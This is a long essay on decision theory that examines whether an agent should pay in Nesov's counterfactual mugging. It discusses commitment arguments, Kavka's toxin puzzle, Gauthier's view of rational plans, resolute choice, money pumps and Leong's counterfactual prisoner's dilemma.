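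Someone can act on any of the first three while keeping their original decision theory, although caring about other worlds does not lead an orthodox CDT agent to pay. Caring about other worlds or suspecting a simulation could give someone born into the problem a reason to pay, but a general commitment cannot.

Rejecting the rivals means giving up one's old decision theory altogether. In Stastny's sketch of how this might go, someone drops CDT because it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, then doubts EDT because of the Smoking Lesion. In that case, a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent seems bound to avoid smoking just to avoid bad news about its health. A common defence of EDT is that the agent can already feel the fondness, so smoking gives it no further evidence of the lesion.

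EDT may still fail in XOR blackmail. An honest predictor writes to an EDT agent that either its house has termites or it will send him money, but not both. The agent pays because paying is evidence that its house has no termites, even though paying doesn't affect whether there are termites.

Other theories may survive these cases, including Son of X, but agents who follow them refuse to pay in a mugging over a digit of pi if they are born into it. Someone who rejects the theories for this reason and concludes that only UDT is left has already assumed that one ought to pay. Stastny points out that whether the agent who pays wins or loses is a matter of perspective. One can say just as naturally that the world in which Omega hands over the money is impossible, so the way to win is to keep the $100.

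Stastny is more convinced by another objection to updateful theories, which is that they depend on anthropic reasoning, or inferences from one's own existence or position in the world. Some combinations of an anthropic rule and a decision theory lead an agent to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. He thinks most of the case for UDT comes from problems like this. But he leaves open whether and how someone who rejects anthropic reasoning should become updateless.

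### Treating a present case as a future one

Demski made a further reply to Leong that would extend the commitment argument to agents born into the problem. He said that one should always consider what one would have committed to ahead of time, and that the argument for treating present cases as if they were future ones seems strong to him. Applied to Nesov's victim, it runs as follows:

1. If you had foreseen this mugging, you would have had good reason to bind yourself to pay.
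2. You should treat a mugging you are already in as you would have treated it had you foreseen it.
3. So you should pay.

An updateful reasoner can accept the first step because it follows from the calculation about binding oneself on Wednesday, but the second step does not. You had reason to bind yourself because doing so would make Omega more likely to pay you, or would be evidence that it would. Once you know that the coin landed tails, neither is true. The second step is therefore an added premise, and it is very close to Stastny's definition of updatelessness as choosing the act you would have wanted to commit to before you learned everything you know now. Telling someone to follow that maxim does not explain why they should be updateless.

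The premise also looks doubtful in ordinary cases. Suppose a homeowner discovers at the end of the year that he could have insured his house against fire for $100. He would have bought the policy had he known about it, but there was no fire. Nobody thinks he should now send the insurer $100, even though in January he would have committed to paying it.

Demski could answer that the insurer would have paid nothing if the house had burned down, whereas Omega would have paid $10,000 on heads to someone who would hand over $100 on tails. That difference is real, but if Demski relies on it, the reason to pay becomes the $10,000 on heads, and the commitment you would have made adds nothing. The refuser has said from the start that the $10,000 should not count once he knows the coin landed tails.

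The second step could still be true. People might accept it because it follows from something they believe about plans or about consistency over time. They would then need to give that belief as their reason, since the value of committing on Wednesday is not a reason to accept the step.

### Designing an agent that will pay

The forum contributor cousin_it preferred to ask which decision theory we would program into an AI. This is the commitment argument, except that a designer chooses the rule and an AI later meets Omega. Arbital sets up its version of Newcomb's problem in the same way. A designer who expects the AI to face a counterfactual mugging has an updateful reason to build it to pay.

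Suppose the designer finishes the program on Wednesday but does not switch it on until Friday, just after the coin has landed tails. The AI starts running only after the toss, but it pays because of a choice the designer made beforehand.

Demski extended this argument in his exchange with Leong. He said that agents are either built or evolve, and that in principle this process cannot be distinguished from thinking ahead. He added that if an updateless agent refuses because its prior already includes the coin landing tails, its makers must have known the result when they built it.

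This explains why an AI might pay in a mugging it had no chance to foresee, but it doesn't give a reason to anyone whose makers had no such plan. If the designer learns before writing the program that the coin landed tails, he is in the same position as Nesov's victim, and an updateful designer will build an AI that refuses. Humans have no designer who expected Omega and wanted us to pay, and Demski says the matter is more complicated for creatures that evolved.

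### Applying the four tests

An updateful reasoner can accept every premise of the argument for committing in advance. He only has to agree that Omega will respond to what he does on Wednesday, and that $4,950 is worth having. But the conclusion doesn't cover a mugging in which the coin was tossed before he was born. Demski's added premise would extend it to that case, but someone who refuses to pay has no reason to accept that premise without further support.

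The argument also does not justify every rule, although it can recommend some odd ones. If an eccentric millionaire offered $10,000 to anyone who adopted the alphabet rule for a week, an updateful agent might have good reason to accept. Without the offer, the agent should avoid the rule by the same reasoning, because it would lead to bad choices for no reward. The recommendation depends on the consequences of adopting a rule, which people can investigate whatever decision theory they hold. It also reveals rather little about the rule itself, since the millionaire's offer makes it profitable to choose alphabetically without making the alphabet a good guide to what is worth choosing.

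The last test is whether the argument alters the agent's preferences or the facts of the case. Committing in advance doesn't change the agent's preferences, but it can change the choice it faces when Omega asks for the money. Someone who has signed the contract that Nesov mentions loses $100 if she pays and $1,000 if she refuses, so she should pay even according to an updateful theory. An agent that has rewritten its code so that it must pay has no decision left to make, so we can explain why it pays without having to persuade it.

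A man who merely resolved on Wednesday to pay can still change his mind. When Omega asks on Friday, paying costs him $100 and refusing costs him nothing, just as in Nesov's case. His calculation on Wednesday was about the effects of committing himself, and it does not settle whether he should pay now that the coin has landed, unless having made the resolution is itself a reason to keep it. If he is going to reconsider and refuse, Omega will have foreseen that, and his resolution was never worth $4,950. An updateful adviser who knew on Wednesday that he would refuse would have told him to sign the contract.

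## From a rational plan to a rational act

The man who resolved on Wednesday to pay Omega would have a reason to pay on Friday if it were rational to carry out any plan that it was rational to adopt. Philosophers argued about this premise long before Nesov described Omega, often when discussing promises and nuclear deterrence. Economists had a similar argument about people whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory.

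### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. A scanner will read your intentions at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You do not have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

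The million is hard to earn because, by the time you have to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon, the money will already be in your account or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you realise tonight that you won't drink the toxin, you don't intend to drink it. Planning to form the intention now and drop it after midnight doesn't help, since someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink either. The deal also rules out hypnosis, forgetting the terms, and hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, so you have no equivalent of the contract that Nesov mentions.

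Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so you cannot form one just because having it would be useful, any more than you can believe something for that reason. He also concludes that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. In such a case, you have to give up rational action, rational intention, or your correct belief that you don't need to drink to get the money.

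The toxin puzzle is a favourable case for the premise about plans. If the scanner never errs, a person who intends to drink and then does so ends up ill for a day and a million dollars richer, whereas someone who pays Omega after tails is only $100 poorer. Anyone who thinks it irrational to drink the toxin is therefore unlikely to accept the premise as a reason to pay Omega.

### Gauthier's case for drinking

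In *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier (1994) argues that you should drink. He begins with a case adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he has no particular feeling for his neighbour. Once she has helped him, helping her would be work with no benefit to him. She can see this too, so she doesn't help him, and they both harvest alone.

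The farmer would do better if he could sincerely assure her of his help, but he can't do that while he believes he will have sufficient reason not to give it. Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about what his reasons will be. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The farmer's aim is that his life go as well as possible.
2. His way of deliberating affects his life through the acts it leads him to choose and also through the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.
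3. The rational way to deliberate is therefore the one that makes his life go best when we count both effects.
4. An act is rational if he would choose it by deliberating in that way.

The last step is to conclude that if a plan is rational, so is carrying it out. The farmer should therefore return his neighbour's help, and you should drink the toxin.

Gauthier offers a comparison to people who find this mad. Suppose that before midnight you could have yourself strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If this would convince the billionaire, you would surely put up with an unpleasant night for a million dollars. You could avoid that night by making up your mind to drink. Few would dispute that this is a reason to make up your mind if you can, but you will still have to pick up the vial in the morning, while someone strapped to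 a couch has no decision left to make. Gauthier expects this objection and relies on his general argument to answer it.

### Making oneself irrational

Gauthier imagines an opponent who agrees that the farmer should become someone who returns help, but says it will still be irrational for him to return it. On this view, it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Gauthier suggests that the opponent might be Derek Parfit, and cites the early pages of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984).

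A comparison with belief supports the opponent's position. A patient may recover faster if she overestimates her chances. That gives her a reason to acquire the belief, but it does not make the belief true. Similarly, one could say that the million dollars gives you a reason to become disposed to drink the toxin without making it a good idea to drink it.

Gauthier replies that acts have no standard like truth, which a belief can fail to meet however useful it is. He thinks acts are rational because of their connection with the agent's aim, and he sees no reason to judge that connection act by act when we could judge it for a whole way of deliberating. He admits that his opponent's position is formally consistent, but he objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, since people who deliberate that way do worse by their own aim. He thinks we should prefer an account without this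 defect if we can find one.

An updateful reasoner could take this argument seriously before he had heard of Omega. He can see that the farmer loses his neighbour's help, and the argument does not require him to value anything he knows will not happen. He can also reject the last step, as Parfit does. A billionaire could pay you to intend almost anything, and if the payment were large enough, Gauthier would have to say that it was rational to carry out the intention. Parfit can say that you were right to take the money but that carrying out the intention would be pointless.

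Parfit (2001) presses the point with a case in which one man keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to make another his slave. The second man's only defence is to become disposed to ignore threats, which he can reasonably expect to protect him because the first man can partly see his dispositions. He acquires this disposition, but then the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The second man was right to acquire his disposition, but it seems absurd that he should now act on it and die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, and later moved to the weaker principle that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.

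### When the gamble goes badly

That change matters a great deal for counterfactual mugging. By 1994, Gauthier held that you should honour a commitment only if, when the time comes, you expect honouring it to leave you better off than if you had made no commitment. As MacIntosh (2022) states the principle, it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never had the intention.

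If you offered $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50, you should still pay the $100, because having it at that price is better than having no deal. If you promised to meet someone tomorrow no matter what, forgetting that you need the day to prepare for an important interview, you should break the promise. Drinking the toxin passes the test, since a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither.

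Gauthier then adds chance to the farming case. Suppose the farmer's life has a value of 5, on some scale, if he and his neighbour each harvest alone. If they help each other, he has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with 8 and a 20 per cent chance of ending up with 0. His expected value from exchanging help is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so the exchange looks worthwhile.

If he offers to return her help only if he is lucky, she will turn him down. She gets 10 if he returns it and 0 if he does not, so the offer is worth 8 to her, and she gets 9 if they harvest alone. She will help him only if he promises to help her whether or not he is lucky. Suppose he promises, she helps, and he is unlucky. The table compares his position with the toxin puzzle and with counterfactual mugging.

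| Case | Result with no commitment | Expected result of a commitment you will keep | Result of keeping it, once you know how things stand | Passes the 1994 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle | Nothing | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Yes |
| Lucky farmer | 5 | 6.4 | 8 | Yes |
| Unlucky farmer | 5 | 6.4 | 0 | No |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | $0 | $4,950 | −$100 | No |

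Gauthier says that the unlucky farmer should not help his neighbour. The same test implies that you should refuse to pay Omega after tails, though his paper does not discuss Omega. So the 1994 version of the best-known philosophical defence of carrying out a rational plan supports refusing.

This verdict is costly for anyone who expects to meet Omega. A farmer who knows he would break his promise if unlucky can't sincerely make it, so he never gets his neighbour's help. Likewise, an agent that knows it would refuse to pay after tails can't sincerely intend to pay, so it forgoes the $4,950 unless it has some outside means of binding itself.

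Gauthier recovers part of the loss by considering policies that cover many occasions, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Someone with a policy compares keeping to it with never having adopted it, counting both what it has already brought in and what it may still bring in. Suppose you have a policy of paying Omega, have just been asked for the first time, and expect one more toss. Keeping to the policy costs you $100 now, but you can expect to gain $4,950 from the later toss. You should pay, because you can expect to end up $4,850 better off than if you had never adopted the policy. If this is the only toss you will ever face, paying leaves you $100 worse off, so you should refuse. But if you won $10,000 on an earlier toss, you should pay even if you expect no more tosses, although nothing you do now can affect that win.

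Nesov's victim can't use this argument, because he has given no assurance and adopted no policy. Gauthier says that someone with no earlier commitment bearing on a choice should do what will make his life go best from then on. The argument therefore doesn't cover a mugging that the agent is born into, even if its last step is sound. One could extend it to this case with the premise Demski added to the commitment argument, that the victim should carry out the plan he *would* have adopted, but Gauthier offers no support for that premise.

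Gauthier's earlier view was much closer to updateless choice. He used to think that the farmer should keep his promise, even when unlucky, if making it was rational given what he knew at the time. He abandoned this view because of what people learn after they decide. When a threat fails, he says, the person who made it knows that he was mistaken to believe it was his best course of action.

This is not quite right. If "best" means having the highest expected value, the belief was true, and it is still true that the unlucky farmer's promise was worth 6.4. He has since learned that it turned out badly. When he decides whether to keep the promise, that is relevant only if he should choose by what he knows now, which an updateless reasoner denies. So this reason for giving up the earlier view assumes the updateful rule. Gauthier's discussion of what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring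 utter disaster on the person who carried them out, provides a better reason. Someone with no opinion about ex ante value may well recoil at the idea of carrying out such a threat merely because making it had been a good gamble. But paying $100 is not a disaster, and an updateless reasoner might think that the example is persuasive mostly because it is horrifying.

### Looking only ahead

Economists approached the question with decision trees, which have branches for the agent's choices and for the possible outcomes of chance events. Separability means that only the branches still ahead matter to a choice. *Dynamic consistency* means carrying out the plan one earlier judged best, with no change in basic preferences. The two can conflict when the best plan at the start includes a step the agent will not want to take.

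Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe three kinds of agent who might face such a plan. A *myopic* agent does whatever looks best at each moment, and so abandons the plan. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will do later and chooses the best course she will actually follow. A *resolute* agent carries out the original plan because she adopted it. Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

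Suppose that all three agents hear of Omega's game before Omega makes its prediction. The myopic agent plans to pay but will refuse after tails, so Omega gives her nothing on heads. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would refuse too, so if she can, she signs a contract that binds her to pay. The resolute agent needs no contract, because she pays if she planned to. She violates separability, since she would keep her $100 if she faced the same choice without the plan. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think that rationality requires sophistication.

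These agents usually have nothing to disagree about. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent whose basic desires stay fixed, who updates by conditioning on what she learns, and who knows that she will choose rationally. One might expect a plan that is rational for her to choose to be rational for her to carry out as well. Before a coin toss, the expected value of a plan is:

½ × (what the plan yields on heads) + ½ × (what the plan yields on tails)

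In an ordinary decision, the first part depends only on what the agent would do after heads, and the second only on what she would do after tails. She can therefore get the largest total by maximizing each part separately. So an agent who looks only ahead will choose the same acts as one who carries out the best original plan.

Omega breaks this pattern by making the first part depend on what you would do after tails. If you would pay, the two parts are $5,000 and −$50, and if you would refuse, both are zero. Refusing therefore maximizes the second part but reduces the first by $5,000. So planning and acting can conflict even for an agent with ordinary expected-utility preferences and no weakness of will.

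### The mother who tossed a coin

For economists, the conflict usually came from unusual preferences, and some used it to argue that those preferences were irrational. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina answered them with an example about a mother. Gustafsson (2022) discusses the example in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

The mother has one treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either of them outright. Expected utility theory can't represent this preference if the only outcomes are that Abigail gets the treat and that Benjamin gets it. If each is worth 1, the toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, which is also 1.

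The mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If she considers only what lies ahead and her preferences haven't changed, she should agree. She should also agree after every later toss, so neither child will ever get the treat. In Machina's example, she refuses because Benjamin has had his chance.

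In Machina's view, the mother has already borne the risk that Benjamin would win, and that risk still matters to what she should do even though it has passed. His critics had argued that people with such preferences would make plans and then fail to carry them out. To reach that conclusion, they had to assume that once the coin has landed, the mother ignores the possibility that Benjamin could have won. But what she prefers after one result depends on what could have happened under the other. Machina therefore accused his critics of begging the question, because the dispute was about whether such preferences are rational.

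He seems right about this argument. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the critics must assume both separability and that people rank a plan the same way as a single act with the same results. They also suggest that people may have preferences like the mother's because they value chances for their own sake. If a 50% chance of the treat is worth 0.6 of a treat to each child, the toss is worth 1.2 treats in total, while giving the treat to one child outright is worth only 1.

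Gustafsson thinks the mother can respect separability after all. She evidently cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes for her. Once Abigail has won the toss, only giving the treat to her is fair. The mother can therefore refuse to toss again by considering only the outcomes still open to her, one of which includes a fact about the past.

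### Whether the charge carries over to Omega

Machina's defence does not directly help Nesov's victim, because it relies on preferences that connect the two sides of the coin, and in the mugging Omega connects them instead. The mother refuses to toss again because, after the first toss, she would rather Abigail had the treat. The victim wants money. He values a dollar on tails the same whatever would have happened on heads, and he takes no satisfaction in having run a risk. He does not prefer to be $100 poorer, and giving him a preference that made him want to pay would change the case.

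So a refuser who relies on separability is not overriding any unusual preference of the victim's, but he still has to give the victim a reason to believe the principle. The natural evidence comes from sunk costs, such as the price of the cinema ticket. Someone who looks only ahead will leave a dull film, but so will someone who follows the plan he judged best when he bought the ticket, which was to leave if the film was dull.

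The same is true of every ordinary case where the payoff on one branch does not depend on what the agent would do on another. For an agent with expected-utility preferences, looking ahead and following the best original plan lead to the same act, so these cases support both rules equally. A refuser who cites them is extrapolating from cases where the two rules agree to one where they differ. This does not beg the question, but a payer can just as easily extrapolate from the same cases to support paying.

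Cases where the rules recommend different acts, such as the toxin puzzle, could in principle be better evidence. But Kavka thinks you would have no reason to drink the toxin, whereas Gauthier thinks you would be mad not to be the sort of person who would drink it.

### The defence of separability

Gustafsson argues for separability as part of a defence of expected utility theory. He claims that someone with irrational preferences can become a *money pump*, who keeps paying for trades until he is back where he started. In his opening example, an academic prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The academic pays a dean $20 for each of three exchanges and finishes with his original contract and $60 less. He could escape this by being resolute, which means planning to refuse every trade and sticking to the plan. Gustafsson tries to block this escape by asking what sticking to the plan would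 involve.

It might mean that the plan changes what you prefer, or that it leaves you unable to do anything else. He replies that a plan with either effect is an extra option that the original decision problem did not include. Applied to Omega, this means that someone who has come to enjoy paying, or who has rewritten his own code, no longer faces Nesov's problem, and a payer can agree with that.

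Another possibility is that you care about keeping to your plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the mere fact that you once decided something gives you no reason to do it now. That is plausible in ordinary cases too. If you decided this morning to walk home by the canal, and your reason for going that way no longer holds, the decision itself is a poor reason to do it. The argument counts against some forms of resolute choice, and it would trouble the man who relies on his Wednesday resolution. It does not affect UDT, because a UDT agent pays on account of the policy's ex ante value, whether or not it made a plan beforehand.

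The remaining case is an agent who carries out the plan even though he now prefers not to. Gustafsson says it is irrational to choose against what you prefer all things considered. A defender of the plan might answer that following it is better than never having adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this comparison is no longer relevant, because the alternative is now something the agent prefers to following the plan. In counterfactual mugging, the alternative to a policy of paying was at first a game worth nothing to you, but after tails it is keeping your $100.

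This reply gives the victim no new reason to refuse, on either of two readings of "prefer". If it means that keeping the $100 has the higher ex interim value, everyone agrees that he prefers to keep it, but saying that he should act on that preference only restates the updateful rule. If it means what he favours after weighing everything he thinks relevant, a victim who pays because he goes by ex ante value does not prefer to keep the money, so he is not choosing against his preference. The reply works better against the academic with the three contracts, whose preferences themselves are under examination and who could not defend sticking to his plan by pointing to a predictor.

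The philosopher Brian Hedden offers a more general basis for separability. He holds that the requirements of rationality apply to a person at a particular time, or a *time-slice*, and not to the person's whole life. If he is right, failing to carry out Wednesday's plan on Friday need not be irrational, even if every time-slice would have done better had they all kept to the plan. According to Gustafsson, Hedden compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players each end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson rejects the comparison for money pumps because the two players want different things, while the time-slices in his cases all have the same preferences and should be able to coordinate.

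In the mugging, the victim's basic preferences also stay the same, but his information changes when he learns that the coin landed tails. The time-slice that faces Omega can ignore every earlier plan and still ask either which policy has the highest value by the prior or which act has the highest value by its present beliefs. Hedden's restriction to a single time rules out an appeal to Wednesday's resolution, but it doesn't rule out UDT's calculation, which the agent does entirely at the moment of choice. To rule out that calculation, a refuser must add that the time-slice should rank its options using only its present beliefs, which is the rule the payer asked him to justify.

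## The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong wanted an argument for paying that did not average over a side of the coin that never came up. He posted one on 21 December 2019, four days after asking his question, in a post that GreaterWrong titles "The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma". He says he and cousin_it thought of the case independently. Leong had asked what was wrong with an agent that doesn't care about the selves it knows it is not, and cousin_it replied with a game that such an agent would lose.

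Omega tosses a fair coin and tells you the result. Whichever side came up, it asks you for $100. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Omega makes the prediction before you decide and is never wrong.

| Policy | Outcome on heads | Outcome on tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
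| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The game combines two counterfactual muggings, one for each side of the coin. If the coin lands tails, your answer decides whether you lose $100, and the answer you would have given on heads decides whether you receive $10,000. It resembles a prisoner's dilemma between you and the person you would have been had the coin landed the other way.

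### Worse off on either side

In the new game, payers do better than refusers after both heads and tails, whereas in counterfactual mugging they do better only on average. Suppose again that 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each meet Omega, and an experimenter looks only at those who saw tails. The 500 payers among them have gained $4,950,000 in total, and the 500 refusers have gained nothing. Unlike in counterfactual mugging, payers come out ahead whether the experimenter counts everyone or only those who saw a particular side of the coin.

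Leong concludes that an agent who considers only the branch it is in ends up worse off in that branch. He takes this to mean that we should evaluate policies, not individual acts.

Always paying also beats never paying whatever the prior probability of heads, even one in a million. Leong uses this to build a version that replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Omega tells you whether the digit is odd or even, asks for $100 either way, and pays $10,000 if you would have paid when told the opposite. The opposite is mathematically impossible, but Omega only has to predict how you would respond to hearing it, just as one can ask what a program would output when given a false input.

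Cousin_it added that he couldn't think of a case where an agent who ignores its other possible selves is certain to do better. If payoffs depend only on the agent's policy, no such case can exist. A policy that paid more on both heads and tails would also have a higher average payoff, so an updateless agent would follow it.

However, always paying is not the best policy in every branch. If the coin lands tails, someone who pays only on heads gets $10,000, which is $100 more than someone who always pays. Another contributor asked Leong why an agent who has seen the coin could not refuse to pay and still be someone who would have paid on the other side. Leong answered that an agent who reasons updatefully after one result will reason the same way after the other, and so will get nothing. He is right about anyone who applies the same rule to both sides. Only people who treat heads and tails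 differently for no good reason can get the full $10,000, and half of them lose $100 instead.

### Two answers that go together

A commenter on Leong's post raised the main objection, saying they would pay in this game, but to get the $10,000 in the actual world. Your answer on tails and the answer you would have given on heads come from the same way of deciding. If you pay now, you would very probably have paid on the other side too, so Omega will have predicted that and you will get the money. In counterfactual mugging, no such money is available after tails, so you can refuse to pay there and still pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma without contradiction.

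Let a be the probability that an updateful EDT agent would have paid on the other side, given that it pays now, and b the same probability given that it refuses. The agent expects 10,000a − 100 dollars from paying and 10,000b dollars from refusing, so it pays whenever a exceeds b by more than one percentage point. It can calculate this even when it is certain that the coin landed tails. A CDT agent refuses on both sides and gets nothing, because it reasons that its act can't change a prediction that has already been made.

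Some decision theories link similar choices without treating them merely as evidence of each other. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, explains how functional decision theory (FDT) handles a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. If one calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2, another must too, even though the two have no causal connection. An FDT agent similarly reasons that its twin will make the same choice it does, so it cooperates.

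Forum contributors had much the same disagreement about a prisoner's dilemma in which you play against the version of yourself that saw the coin land the other way. One thought an agent following timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of linked choices, would defect for the same reason it would not pay Omega. He withdrew the claim when someone pointed out that the agent's decision procedure also determines what the other version does, and therefore what Omega actually predicted.

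So the result in LessWrong's entry, that an updateful agent receives nothing whichever way the coin lands, holds for CDT but not for updateful agents in general. Demski made the same correction when Leong posted the version with pi. He also doubted that the game gives people a reason to consider other branches. Someone who pays here but refuses in the mugging can say that paying here is sure to be better even in their own branch.

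The CDT agent loses money because of how it evaluates acts. It would refuse to pay even if it forgot how the coin had landed. An EDT agent remembers the result and still pays.

### Leong's principle about known facts

Leong tried to answer by stating exactly what he thought the refuser believed, which was that any fact you know before you decide must hold in every option you consider. This principle implies that after tails, you should compare paying with refusing only in situations where the coin landed tails. He thought the new game showed that following the principle leads to a loss.

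But the principle fixes only the coin. It leaves open whether to suppose that your answer on heads would have changed along with your answer on tails. Leong preferred to treat the two answers as independent. He said that to compare options at all, we have to set aside some of what we know about how we decide, because an agent that knew it would choose the best option could not consistently imagine choosing a worse one. He also wanted to set aside the knowledge that we would decide the same way on heads and tails, so that paying on only one side remained possible.

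The reader replied that the two answers were very unlikely to differ. If twins play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, painting one room green and the other blue should not affect whether they cooperate, and whether a coin lands heads or tails is the same kind of detail. Leong agreed after further thought. An agent may know that it will act the same way in both cases before it knows what it will do, and it can then treat the $10,000 as depending on what it does now.

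This concession saves the principle. If you hold the coin at tails in every option but let your answer on heads vary with your answer on tails, you pay in the new game. Holding the coin at tails still leads you to refuse in counterfactual mugging, because *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that nothing else in reality will go differently whatever you do. The game therefore refutes the principle only when it is combined with the assumption that the two answers are independent, which someone who refuses in counterfactual mugging doesn't need.

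The reader rejected the principle for a different reason. Parfit's hitchhiker knows that she has reached town, but the reader thinks this fact depends on her decision to pay, so she should not hold it fixed. How Omega's coin landed does not depend on anyone's decision. The reader's rule is to hold fixed whatever doesn't depend on your choice, which means paying the driver, paying in Leong's game and refusing to pay in the mugging. Leong called making an exception for cases like the prisoner's dilemma an "unprincipled fudge", but the reader applies the same rule to all three cases.

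### Charging $200 on one side

Leong suggested repairing the argument by having Omega ask for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, while keeping the reward at $10,000. Even if you know that you would pay $100 and that you decide consistently, you can no longer be sure that you would pay $200, so he suspected that you would have to compare whole policies.

| Policy | Outcome on heads | Outcome on tails | Value before the toss |
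|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,800 | +$9,850 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$200 | +$4,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The change makes no difference to a CDT agent, which still refuses both requests and gets nothing. It makes very little difference to an EDT agent, which now pays on tails if doing so raises the probability that it would pay on heads by more than two percentage points. The threshold for paying on heads is still one point. An agent that regards $100 and $200 as similarly small beside $10,000 will easily meet both thresholds, because its two answers will be closely linked.

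A theory that links choices only when they come from the same calculation might have more trouble. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers two agents that run different approximations of one theory. If the approximations are similar enough, the evidential version cooperates, because its choice is still evidence about the other agent's, while the causal version defects. If deciding about $200 counts as a different calculation from deciding about $100, the causal version may refuse to pay whichever way the coin lands and get nothing.

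But the requests are still related. Suppose the agent knows that if it would pay $200 for the reward, it would also pay $100. Paying on tails then nets it $9,800. Refusing does better only if the agent is more than 98 per cent confident that it would refuse to pay $200 but would pay $100. It would be hard to be that confident, because an agent that refuses on tails loses $100 and gains nothing by paying on heads.

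A much higher price would be a bigger problem for EDT. If Omega charged $9,950 on tails, someone who always paid would still gain $50 on tails and $9,900 on heads. An EDT agent would need a link of more than 99.5 percentage points to pay on tails. If the link were weaker and the agent knew on heads that it would refuse on tails, it would refuse on heads too and get nothing on either side.

Leong's own later revision takes the opposite approach. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have chosen had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains all this, tells you how the coin landed, and asks for $1. After you decide, Omega opens the envelope and, if it predicted that you would not have paid, does you $1 million worth of damage. Whichever way the coin lands, always paying costs $1 and never paying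 costs $1 million.

Leong meant this as an argument against the assumption that after an observation one should stop caring about worlds where the observation went differently. The higher stakes make paying more appealing, but they also make it easier for an updateful agent to pay, because a link of just over one part in a million is enough.

The replies to the revised case support this. One reader said he would refuse, because any punishment would depend on a self who didn't exist. Another answered that Omega's prediction about that self was a fact in the actual world, and that someone who announces that he would refuse should expect Omega to have predicted it. This is good advice for an updateful agent, since it concerns evidence about what will happen to him. A third reader asked what the case should add for defenders of CDT who already know that they lose in games with Omega. It is hard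 to see what it adds, since they can reply, as they do to Newcomb's problem, that the predictor rewards irrational people.

### When the answers are not linked

An agent's answer on heads need not be evidence of its answer on tails, or vice versa. It might already know from its own code that it would refuse on heads, so its choice on tails gives it no further information about that. If it is updateful, it will then refuse on tails. If it also knows on heads that it would refuse on tails, it will refuse on heads too. Leong's charge against updateful choice holds in this version, because the agent gets nothing however the coin lands, even if it follows EDT, while an agent that carries out the best policy gets $9,900.

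The refuser can still defend each refusal. After tails, the payer gains $9,900 because he receives $10,000 for what he would have done on heads and pays $100 now. The refuser may wish he were someone who would have paid on heads, but paying on tails won't make him one.

Hedden's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma fits this case better than it fits money pumps, because here the two selves want different things. If you care only about the branch you are in, the self who sees tails wants money on tails and the self who would have seen heads wants money on heads. Each acts rationally and both do badly. Many people accept that outcome between strangers, but it is harder to accept when both selves are following one person's rule. Gauthier would call such a rule self-defeating.

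Gauthier's 1994 test nevertheless distinguishes this game from counterfactual mugging. After tails, someone who keeps to a policy of paying has $9,900 in Leong's game, more than they would have had without the policy, but is $100 worse off in counterfactual mugging. An agent could therefore accept the lesson about self-defeating rules, follow Gauthier's test, and still refuse to pay Omega.

### Giving the other branch some weight

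Leong admitted that his case does not lead all the way to maximising expected value over every branch, but he saw no obvious place to stop short of that. One commenter sketched a compromise between ignoring the branches one has left behind and weighing every outcome from the root of the decision tree. An agent could give earlier points in the tree a weight that shrinks with each step back, for example by half each time. The commenter did not argue for this position.

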